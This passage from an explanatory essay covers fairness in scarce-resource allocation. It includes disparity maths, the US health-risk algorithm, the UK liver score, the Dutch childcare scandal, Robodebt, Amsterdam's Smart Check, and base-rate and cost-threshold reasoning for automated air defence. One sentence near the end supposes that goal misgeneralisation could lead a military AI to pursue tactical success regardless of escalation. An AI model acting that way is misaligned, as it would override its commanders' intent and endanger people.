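where ∝ means "grows in proportion to" and the symbols have these meanings:

- D is the chance of selection in the higher-need group divided by the chance in the lower-need group.
- t is the cut-off score. The fewer the places, the higher it is.
- ρ (rho) is accuracy, the correlation between people's scores and their true need. It runs from 0 to 1.
- Δ (delta) is the difference between the two groups' average need, in standard deviations.

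Suppose need in each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person's score is ρ times their true need plus random noise, and the noise shrinks as ρ rises so the scores always have the same spread. At ρ = 0 the scores are pure noise, and the ranking is a lottery in which both groups have the same chance. As ρ rises, the gap between the two groups' average scores grows, reaching Δ at ρ = 1.

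The height of a bell curve at a distance x from its centre is proportional to exp(−x²/2). Far from the centre, the share of people beyond a cut-off depends mostly on the height of the curve at that point. If the groups' average needs are μ₁ and μ₂, the ratio of the two heights at the cut-off is

exp(−(t − ρμ₁)²/2) / exp(−(t − ρμ₂)²/2) = exp(tρΔ − ρ²(μ₁² − μ₂²)/2)

The t² terms cancel, leaving tρΔ, which grows with the cut-off, and a second term that does not. At high cut-offs, tρΔ is therefore the larger term.

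In their simulation, Moon and colleagues used average needs of 0.8 and 0.3. With a cut-off of 2.5, the exact bell-curve figures are:

| Accuracy ρ | Selected from the higher-need group | Selected from the lower-need group | Ratio D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96% | 0.73% | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 2.2% | 1.0% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 1.4% | 3.2 |

Both groups' chances rise down the table because more people score above the same cut-off. A real agency usually has a fixed number of places. If it can serve 5 per cent of people and the groups are the same size, the ratio rises from about 1.2 at an accuracy of 0.2 to 2.9 at an accuracy of 1.

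The ratio grows exponentially with the cut-off score, but the cut-off rises slowly as the number of places falls. With perfect accuracy, reducing the places from 5 per cent of people to 1 per cent raises the ratio only from 2.9 to about 3.9. With places for 5 per cent, the lower-need group in the simulation still gets about a quarter of them. The "near-total exclusion" that Moon and colleagues describe applies at the extreme limit.

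### Tests on child-welfare and cancer records

The Toronto test used 37,201 case notes, written between 2022 and 2025, on 583 families from the Children's Aid Society of Toronto, a child-welfare agency. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled each note by whether it recorded progress towards the family's goals. A family's risk score was the share of its notes without progress, and the families with the highest scores would get extra staff time and support. The average score was 0.443 for the 178 families in inner Toronto and 0.385 for the 405 in outer Toronto.

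For the American test, the researchers trained a model on cancer-registry records to predict whether a patient would die of breast cancer within five years. The data covered 16,820 Black and 118,662 White patients diagnosed between 2012 and 2021. The model did not use race as an input. Its average predicted risk was 0.418 for Black patients and 0.325 for White patients.

The researchers then calculated who would get a place at different levels of supply. The ratios below compare the group with the higher average score to the other group, using the scores without added noise.

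| Places available for | Simulation | Breast cancer, Black to White | Toronto, inner to outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of people | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% of people | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 5% of people | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

The ratio rises with scarcity in all three columns. The last Toronto figure is fragile because 5 per cent of 583 families is only 29, roughly 16 from inner Toronto and 13 from outer Toronto. The choice of a ratio also matters, because in the simulation the gap between the two groups' chances shrinks from about 16 percentage points when a quarter of people can get a place to 5 when a twentieth can. Moon and colleagues defend the ratio by arguing that rationing makes everyone's chances small, so any difference in percentage points will look small as well.

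The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on scarcity. The researchers imitated a less accurate model by adding random noise to the finished scores. Noise makes a ranking more like a lottery, so it was bound to bring the groups' chances closer together. Neither test compared a worse model with a better one, which might find need that the worse one had missed.

More accurate measurement can reduce the disparity when the allocator measures one group less accurately than the other. Suppose it measures the higher-need group perfectly and the lower-need group with an accuracy of only 0.2, perhaps because that group's records are patchy. At a cut-off of 2.5, the ratio is about 6.1. Measuring both groups perfectly lowers it to 3.2. Moon and colleagues note that uneven accuracy can worsen the disparity and that records are often sparser for marginalised people. Better measurement could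 therefore improve access for the mountain valley, whose patients have few records. The claim that accuracy increases inequality is safest when the allocator already measures both groups equally well.

### Priority lists and fixed shares

Unequal chances can also arise without any scores. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of rationing by category. Under hierarchical prioritisation, an agency serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next. In the category where the budget runs out, everyone has an equal chance of being served. Under weighted prioritisation, each category gets a fixed share of the budget, and its members have equal chances within it.

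One example uses public data from October 2024 on homeless families and single adults in a large North American city. In the example, the city can house 468 people, about 5 per cent of the total. If families come first, 5.5 per cent of refugee claimants and 4.4 per cent of other people get housing, so a refugee claimant's chance is about 26 per cent higher. This happens because refugee claimants are more likely to be in families, even though the rule doesn't mention them. If families get 70 per cent of the places and single adults 30 per cent, the difference falls to 13 per cent.

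Those weights are arbitrary, and the result depends on them. Weights proportional to the size of each category would give everyone the same chance, which would remove the difference and also any priority for families.

When the budget shrinks, fixed shares keep the ratio between two groups' chances the same, provided no category has more places than people. Under a strict hierarchy, the ratio can become arbitrarily large as one group's chances approach zero. Moon and Guha give the example of one group with a 40 per cent chance of getting help and another with a 1 per cent chance. If a small budget increase adds one percentage point to each, the gap stays at 39 points while the ratio falls from 40 to about 20. An official who tracked only the gap would miss that the second group's chance had doubled.

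In effect, the total-benefit rule in the two-district example ranks district A first, while proportional fairness gives each district a fixed half of the money.

### When unequal selection is fair

An authority cannot tell from any of these ratios whether a difference is unjust. In the American cancer data, 10.7 per cent of Black patients and 5.5 per cent of White patients died of breast cancer within five years, a ratio of almost 2. With places for 5 per cent of patients, Black patients were also about twice as likely as White patients to be selected. That allocation looks reasonable if the purpose is to prevent deaths. Adding noise to the scores would make the chances more equal by taking places from the group in which more people die. Moon and colleagues call a group advantaged if the allocation system favours it, and they acknowledge that such a group can be historically disadvantaged.

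However, a patient with a higher score does not always have a stronger claim. A patient may be at high risk of death because no treatment will help, and someone at lower risk would then gain more from the place. The score may also measure something other than need, as in the American health-risk algorithm that used past spending as a proxy for need. Even a real difference in need may result from earlier neglect. If the valley's patients are sicker because their clinic closed, a ranking by need would help them, but a ranking by benefit per euro would place them lower because treating them without a clinic costs more.

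Advocates of efficiency can point out that equity also harms people. Moving from (100, 0) to (33.3, 33.3) takes 66.7 years of healthy life from A to give 33.3 to B, and the total-benefit rule counts a year the same whoever receives it. This loss matters most when supply is short. Cao and colleagues report that 43,617 people joined the American waiting list for a kidney in 2021, while surgeons performed 25,490 transplants. A fair rule that wastes life-years during such a shortage needs a good justification.

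The economist John Harsanyi argued for maximising total benefit by asking what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Someone equally likely to live in either district could expect 50 years under the total-benefit rule, 37.5 under proportional fairness and 33.3 under max-min fairness. Rawls used a similar thought experiment but reached the opposite answer, because he thought it unreasonable to gamble with one's basic prospects. The alpha-fairness formula has the same form as economists' formula for risk aversion, which Anthony Atkinson adapted to inequality in 1970. On this interpretation, α measures how much expected benefit a person would give up to avoid ending up in B with nothing. I doubt that many people would choose an α of zero if the benefit were access to medical care.

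Bertsimas and colleagues give another reason for using the total: if the winners can compensate the losers with money, the allocator should make the total as large as possible and leave fairness to the payments. This works in principle for airlines but badly for patients, because A can't transfer years of life to B, and money won't help someone who has died waiting.

Equality has a different problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection. If equality were all that mattered, an authority could improve matters by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. Suppose B's hospitals can absorb only 40 units of money, which buy 20 years. A strict demand for equal benefits would hold A at 20 years too, leaving 40 units unspent. The full version of max-min fairness avoids this by raising the worst-off party as far as possible and then doing the same for the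 next, so B would get 20 years and A would get 60.

None of the three rules levels down in this sense, because each requires spending whatever can still help someone. The objection applies to audits that check only whether groups have equal chances, since an agency can pass one by closing the programme. It also applies to Moon and Guha's model of weighted prioritisation, where money left over after an agency has served a whole category goes unspent. Moon and Guha made that assumption to keep the model simple, and they say many real agencies redirect the surplus.

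### The case for lotteries

A kidney or a hostel bed can't be divided the way money can. If two people have equally strong claims to one bed, a lottery at least gives each of them an even chance. It also prevents a small and possibly meaningless difference in scores from deciding the outcome every time. Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argued in a 2024 position paper that allocations of scarce resources made with machine learning should be partly random.

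Moon and colleagues suggest a compromise called banding. The agency gives equal priority to everyone whose score is above a certain level, then draws lots among them. With the average needs from their simulation, perfect accuracy and places for 5 per cent of people, the options compare as follows:

| Who enters the draw | Ratio of the groups' chances | Average need of those served |
|---|---|---|
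| Nobody: the top 5% get the places | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| The top 25% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Everyone | 1.0 | 0.55 |

An open lottery ignores information about need, so the expected average need of the people it selects is the same as the whole population's, 0.55. Moon and Guha accept that an allocation without priorities may be ethically or politically impossible when some people's needs are much more acute than others'. Drawing lots between a patient who will die this month and one who can safely wait a year would treat them equally only in giving them the same chance.

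Moon and colleagues say the imprecision of older systems accidentally protects groups that rank low, because random errors sometimes let their members through. But a caseworker's errors are rarely random, and the researchers cite evidence of racial bias in caseworkers' decisions. With a deliberate lottery, the agency can publish the odds and anyone can check them. A lottery is easiest to defend when the band of scores it covers is about as wide as the scores' margin of error, because then the allocator doesn't know who within the band has the greater need.

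## Allocation systems that harmed some groups more than others

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to help choose who gets one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a widely used product of this kind and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

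### Spending as a proxy for need

The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for the programme, and prompted doctors to consider it for their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

Outside auditors can usually see only a commercial system's decisions. Obermeyer and colleagues also had the inputs and objective of the system they studied, along with the health records and insurance payments of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They could therefore compare each score with the patient's later costs and severity of illness.

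The score predicted cost almost equally well for the two groups. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 a year and care for White patients cost $4,995. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than White patients with the same score.

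The two findings are consistent because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, about $1,800 a year less among people with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. Whatever the cause, a more accurate forecast of spending would only have reproduced the gap more closely.

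The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used people's actual health in the year being predicted, which no allocator can know in advance.

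A second experiment shows what a usable replacement might achieve. The researchers trained three models that differed only in what they predicted, then tested them on the third of the data they had held back from training. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
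|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Selecting patients by predicted illness instead of predicted cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group was also less costly and considerably sicker, so it better suits a programme meant to manage illness than one meant to find expensive patients.

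An audit that checked only whether Black and White patients had equal chances of reaching the top group would have wrongly rated the cost model above the illness model. About 12 per cent of the sample was Black. Black patients were about 1.2 times as likely as White patients to reach that group under the cost model, and about 2.7 times as likely under the illness model. As in the cancer data that Moon and colleagues used, the more unequal result favoured the group in greater need.

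Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that figure 18.3 per cent, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The company and the researchers then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess to 7,758. They planned to develop the idea for a later version of the product. Press reports identified the company as Optum, part of UnitedHealth. In October 2019, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth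 to stop relying on the algorithm unless the company could show that the algorithm did not discriminate.

### Five years of benefit from a liver

British transplant officials chose to measure expected benefit, which avoided the mistake of measuring spending, but how far ahead they predicted it caused problems.

Until 2018, livers from deceased donors in the UK went to regional transplant centres, which chose patients by estimated need. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* instead uses a national computer system to find the patient who would benefit most. The aim was to gain more years of life from each liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The scheme applies mainly to livers from donors who died of brain injury. Livers from donors who died after their heart stopped still go to a transplant centre, which chooses the patient.

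Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the two statistical models behind the scheme. One predicts survival on the waiting list and the other predicts survival after a transplant. The Transplant Benefit Score is the difference between them over the next five years:

score = expected days alive with a transplant − expected days alive without one

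The five-year limit can send a liver to the patient who would gain fewer years from it. Suppose a 30-year-old would live two years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without and 12 with. The transplant would give the younger patient 28 extra years and the older patient 11. But within five years, the younger patient gains three years and the older patient four, so the liver goes to the older patient. The score fails here even as a measure of efficiency, because it leaves out most of the years gained.

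Researchers modelled the effect using records from 1,808 patients whom the Scottish transplant unit assessed between 2002 and 2023. Patients aged 60 or over were no more ill than those aged 25 to 49 on three standard measures of liver disease. Their median results were very different:

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
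| Predicted survival after a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Five years is 1,826 days, so a younger patient with a predicted survival of 861 days without a transplant can score at most 965, well below the median for older patients, even if the operation is certain to succeed. In the modelling, some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer while their disease was still too mild for the waiting list, but many younger patients had to be extremely ill to reach such a score.

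The predictions may also be wrong. The sickest patients on a waiting list often leave it because they get a liver, so nobody sees how long they would have lived without one. A model trained on such records can overestimate how safely the rest can wait. In a March 2023 letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues reported results from the score that made no medical sense and asked for more transparency. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues went further in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, questioning whether health systems should use predictive algorithms for this purpose at all. They wrote that some younger patients seemed unable to get a transplant however ill they became.

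BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than those over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that such decisions are difficult and that the system saves lives. There is evidence that it does, since deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and death rates became more equal across age groups. Someone who can wait may also get the next liver, while someone with a few months to live probably won't. On this view, the scheme made the risk of dying while waiting more equitable at the expense of equity in how long people spend ill.

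The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. Since then the share has varied between 6 and 12 per cent, over a period that includes the pandemic. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

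Patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts, have been among the scheme's main critics. Doctors typically diagnose it in people in their twenties or thirties, and only a transplant can save their lives. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asked for a review of the weight given to age and for peer review of the calculation. A committee reviewing the scheme then recommended in a draft that a new score reflect need and no longer use age without adjustment. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a reply to that draft, welcomed both changes. It also asked officials to keep the older arrangement for livers from donors whose hearts had stopped until the new system proved fair, because that arrangement let doctors help patients the score had passed over.

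The committee has finished its work. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, one of the doctors who wrote the 2023 letter, would oversee the implementation of the changes.

### Dutch parents and the childcare benefit

An allocation system can also distribute burdens, such as fraud investigations. The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013, the tax authority used a model trained on past applications to score new ones by their risk of being wrong. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that these officials got no explanation of the scores.

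One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The model's objective was to find incorrect claims, and it did not account for the harm to honest parents. Because nationality was an input, this harm fell more heavily on foreigners.

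The worst damage came after selection, and some families lost their homes. The tax authority read the law as all or nothing, and until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court agreed. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove payment of a small personal contribution could have to repay all of it. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from paying in instalments.

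Investigators selected some of the victims without the model, by stopping payments to whole groups of parents who used a childminding agency under suspicion. The National Ombudsman criticised one such operation in 2017, and a lawyer for the parents, journalists and two MPs uncovered much of the rest. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned on 15 January 2021.

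Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 children of parents affected by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal whom the authorities placed in care between 2015 and 2020. Accounts of the scandal often mention these placements, but when the agency compared affected families with similar ones in 2022, it found no sign that the scandal had made placement more likely. This doesn't rule out that the scandal led to placements in individual families, but the count alone doesn't show that it did.

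The state offers each recognised victim at least €30,000, with more for those who can show greater losses. It had recognised more than 40,000 parents by 2025, and many were still waiting for a decision on their full losses.

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme, often cited in discussions of harmful AI, applied a simple rule to tax records and used no machine learning.

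Australians on working-age benefits report their earnings every two weeks, and the benefit shrinks as earnings rise. The tax office has only a person's total earnings over a longer period, usually a year. Robodebt divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every two weeks of the year. If this was more than the person had reported, the system calculated a debt, which the person then had to disprove, often with payslips several years old.

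Suppose someone earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight.

- Annual earnings are 13 × 1,600 = A$20,800, an average of A$800 a fortnight.
- The rule calculates an overpayment of (800 − 150) × 0.5 = A$325 for each fortnight on benefits.
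- Over 13 fortnights, this produces a debt of A$4,225, although the person owes nothing.

The average would have been right for someone who earned A$800 every fortnight, so the rule did the most harm to people with irregular work, such as casual employees and students. They were also the most likely to have moved on and off benefits.

Legal challenges ended the practice. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. A class action followed, and in 2021 a federal judge approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation. The judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government also agreed to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts.

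In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal to cabinet did not disclose this. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In September 2025, after lawyers used the commission's evidence to reopen the case, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

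### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam officials knew this history when they built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published an account of the project based on access to the model and its test results. The city had consulted experts, hired outside auditors, and chosen a type of model whose workings officials could inspect. The city also left nationality, gender and age out of the model's inputs.

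Developers often start by leaving out sensitive information such as nationality, but other data can carry the same bias. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of previous offences, which may reflect biased policing. Smart Check, Amsterdam's system for screening welfare applications, learned from earlier investigations by city staff, and its first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reweighted the past cases in training until the errors in their test data were more evenly spread.

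In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on new applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often than other applicants, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city then abandoned the model.

The bias may have returned because the correction balanced errors among past applicants, which did not guarantee the same balance among new ones. Some of the reversal could also be chance, because a short pilot contains few wrongly flagged people in each group. Neither explanation was a reason for the city to continue, because the model had shown no gain in accuracy that could justify the risk.

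The city's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, had opposed Smart Check from the start. Its members objected to treating applicants as suspects, and spreading suspicion more evenly across groups did not address that objection.

### Sorting the cases

Most of these cases involve more than one of the three faults: misalignment, unreliability, and an unjust instruction carried out as given. The table lists the main fault in each case.

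| System | Main fault | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US health-risk algorithm | Misalignment | It predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but the programme was for patients with complex health needs. |
| UK liver score | Misalignment | The scheme's aims included fair access and more years of life, but the score counted only days within five years. |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Unjust instruction | Officials and judges upheld full repayment for small faults, and officials supplied nationality to the model. |
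| Robodebt | Unjust instruction | The rule worked as designed, and lawyers had warned that the design did not fit the law. |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Unreliability | Fairness was among the designers' aims, but the model's errors moved to other groups. |

The American case is less clear than it appears in the table, because the care programme was also meant to save money. If a hospital cared only about savings, predicting cost would have been a reasonable choice, and the fault would lie in the hospital's aim. Conversely, Robodebt would be a case of misalignment if a minister sincerely believed that averaging found real debts, because the rule didn't do what the minister wanted. That defence is much weaker for the officials who had read the legal warning.

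The designers of the liver scheme may not have foreseen what a five-year limit would do to younger patients, but once the effect was public, keeping the score became a decision. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) describes policies that an advisory group agrees and that are regularly reviewed, with the principles discussed at annual meetings with patient groups. The longer a known effect persists under regular review, the harder it is to call it an oversight.

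The same scheme also shows that institutions can correct an error much faster than they can change what a system is designed to achieve. On 11 September 2019, an untested software change altered which patients appeared on the list for an offer. NHS Blood and Transplant removed it eight days later. In 2025, PSC Support complained that officials had agreed to other adjustments to the scheme but had not made them in more than five years. The software change was clearly a mistake, but a change to the score gives some patients livers that would otherwise have gone to others, so someone has to defend it.

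A similar dispute could arise over a programme that Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began in January 2026. It is testing AI-assisted review of requests for certain treatments in six states. Private companies run the reviews and receive a share of the spending they prevent. On its own, this payment would reward them for refusing treatment even when a patient needs it. Medicare has added safeguards, including adjusting the payment for quality and requiring a clinician to make any decision to refuse.

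None of this proves that the programme has harmed anyone. Obermeyer and colleagues' method would be a good way to find out. Auditors could compare patients whose requests the companies refused with similar patients whose requests they approved, and check whether some groups became sicker than others after a refusal.

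## Why an automated defence system fires on a harmless contact

The border battery in the opening example fired on a cargo plane because its designers scored it only on the attackers it let through. Real air defence systems follow more elaborate rules. They usually go from a radar echo to a missile launch in five steps, and an error at any step can make the system fire on a harmless contact. A contact is an object, or apparent object, that a sensor reports.

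### From radar echo to missile

| Step | What happens | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes. | Interference produces an echo where there is no object. |
| Track | A computer joins successive echoes into a path with a speed and a heading. | The computer joins echoes from two different objects. |
| Classify | The system sorts the track into a category, such as airliner or missile. | A harmless aircraft has the speed and path of a threat. |
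| Choose | The system ranks the threats and selects a target. | The ranking relies on a wrong prediction of where a missile will land. |
| Engage | The system or an operator launches a missile, which steers towards the target. | The missile homes in on another object nearby. |

Machines largely carry out the first four steps, and many systems can also carry out the fifth. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by a Stockholm peace research institute, counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defence systems. The systems' operating principle has hardly changed since American engineers built the first one during the Second World War, and they generally classify contacts by speed and trajectory.

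For example, the computer in the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, checks whether a contact is approaching, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed is within a set range. Crews update air defence systems with the flight paths of civilian and friendly planes to protect those planes. Many missile defence systems also have identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query to the contact. The right reply identifies a friend, but a contact that doesn't reply may also be a friend with a broken transponder.

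People keep the most control over the last step, firing. In what SIPRI calls human-in-the-loop mode, an operator must approve each launch. In human-on-the-loop mode, the system fires by itself unless the operator stops it. The American Patriot system offers both. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, argued in *Patriot Wars* that its automatic mode was a poor fit for its job. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic for that mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot watches lower altitudes, where much more can be mistaken for a missile. Commanders would also have tolerated far more mistakes in a nuclear war.

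### One hostile contact in 100,000

Suppose that one contact in 100,000 is hostile. The system detects 99 per cent of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Over ten million contacts:

- 100 are hostile, and the system flags 99 of them.
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and the system flags about 10,000 of them.

The probability that a flagged contact is hostile is therefore

99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

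The system classifies 99.9 per cent of all contacts correctly, yet only about 1 per cent of its alarms are caused by real threats. People tend to guess a much higher figure because they overlook the base rate, which is how common real threats are among everything the system examines.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for software that detects computer break-ins. In a small network that logged a million records a day, about 20 of them from attacks, even a detector that caught every attack could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms were to be genuine. The false-alarm rate matters most in air defence too. Raising detection from 99 to 100 per cent barely changes the 1 per cent share of alarms that are genuine, while cutting false alarms a hundredfold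 raises it to about 50 per cent. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that people in the field still had no clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles nine times, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights over 30 days, according to a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. With 60 Patriot units in operation, the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. Even an error rate of one in a million would produce two errors in two million observations.

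The base rate also changes with the situation. In a mass attack, one contact in ten might be hostile, and then 99 per cent of the same system's alarms would be correct. This creates a trap for systems that learn from data, because developers often give them far more examples of attacks than they will meet in service. If half the training examples are hostile, a flag there means a 99.9 per cent chance of an attacker. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to correct such a figure when only the base rate has changed. The correction is simplest with odds, the probability that a contact is hostile divided by the probability that it is harmless:

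new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

The training odds of 990 to 1 shrink to about 1 to 101, which is again 1 per cent. Without the correction, an operator could see "99.9 per cent hostile" on screen for a contact that is almost certainly harmless.

A silent transponder is weak evidence of an attack. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999), a paper from a research institute that works for the Pentagon, uses invented figures in which 40 per cent of friendly aircraft and 90 per cent of hostile ones fail to answer an IFF query. With those figures, silence multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. For the cargo plane, the chance would rise from one in 100,000 to about one in 44,000.

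### When a 1 per cent chance is enough to fire

Even a 1 per cent chance of an attack can justify firing if the attack would be terrible enough. Let p be the probability that a contact is hostile, L_false the loss from a wrongful engagement, and L_miss the loss from a missed attack. Correct decisions cost nothing in this simple version. Firing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false, and holding fire has an expected loss of p × L_miss. Firing is better when

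p × L_miss > (1 − p) × L_false

which rearranges to

p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

Elkan derives the same kind of threshold for classifiers in general and points out that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly block a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Suppose the designers count a missed attack as 200 times worse than a wrongful engagement. The threshold is then 1/201, or about 0.5 per cent, so the system fires at the flagged contact. Over ten million contacts, it fires on 10,000 harmless ones and stops 99 attackers. Under the designers' weighting, firing is the better choice because the wrongful engagements produce a loss of 10,000 units, while letting the 99 attackers through would produce a loss of 19,800.

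Suppose that one wrongful engagement in 1,000 starts a war, and that the war does 9,000 times as much harm as the engagement itself. This adds an expected 9 units to L_false, raising it from 1 to 10. The threshold rises to 10/210, or 4.8 per cent, and the system holds fire.

The radar, the classifier and the 1 per cent are the same in both versions. Engineers who tested the first version against its specification would find nothing wrong, because the specification itself leaves out a loss. The border battery is the extreme case. Its L_false is zero, which makes its threshold zero, so it fires whenever there is any chance of an attack.

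A missed attack can also start a war, so counting the risk of escalation doesn't always favour restraint. With these error rates, the system should fire if a missed attack is more than about 101 times as bad as a wrongful engagement, counting the risk of war from each. Nobody can estimate that ratio precisely, but leaving out the risk from either one means assuming it is zero.

Ralston's paper separates what engineers can measure from what commanders have to judge. In its example, four sources of identification can produce 54 combinations of readings. A rule of engagement specifies whether to fire on each combination, so there are about 10^16 possible rules. Only 55 are worth considering, and the most cautious of these is never to fire. The next allows fire only on the combination that points most strongly to an enemy, and each later rule adds the next strongest combination until the system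 always fires. Tests of the sensors determine the 55 rules. The choice among them depends on the base rate and on the losses, which Ralston describes as subjective judgments by command authorities.

Judgments about which error is worse vary. In Ralston's example, the worst error is to declare a friend hostile, the reverse of the 200-to-1 ratio above. Prospective buyers of the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun designed to be able to fire without approval, worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. According to the manufacturer, all its users at the time of SIPRI's survey had set it to require an operator's approval. Chinese researchers may lean the other way. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers, unlike American military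 analysts, worried mainly about missed threats.

A system that learns from experience could develop the same gap even if nobody writes down a loss function. CNAS suggests that goal misgeneralisation might produce systems that pursue tactical success without regard for escalation.

### What a second sensor adds

The designers can greatly reduce false alarms without settling the argument about losses. If they add an infrared camera with the same error rates as the radar, and the two sensors err independently, the camera will flag about 10 of the 10,000 harmless contacts that the radar flags, and 98 of the 99 hostile ones. A contact that both sensors flag then has a 98/108, or about 91 per cent, probability of being hostile, which is far above either threshold.

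The table compares the options over ten million contacts, with a missed attack still costing 200 units.

| Rule | Attackers missed | Harmless contacts fired on | Total loss if L_false is 1 | Total loss if L_false is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fire | 100 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Fire when the radar flags a contact | 1 | 10,000 | 10,200 | 100,200 |
| Fire when both sensors flag it | 2 | 10 | 410 | 500 |

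Waiting for both sensors lets one more attacker through, but it spares almost all the harmless contacts. It is the best of the three rules whether or not we count the harm from escalation.

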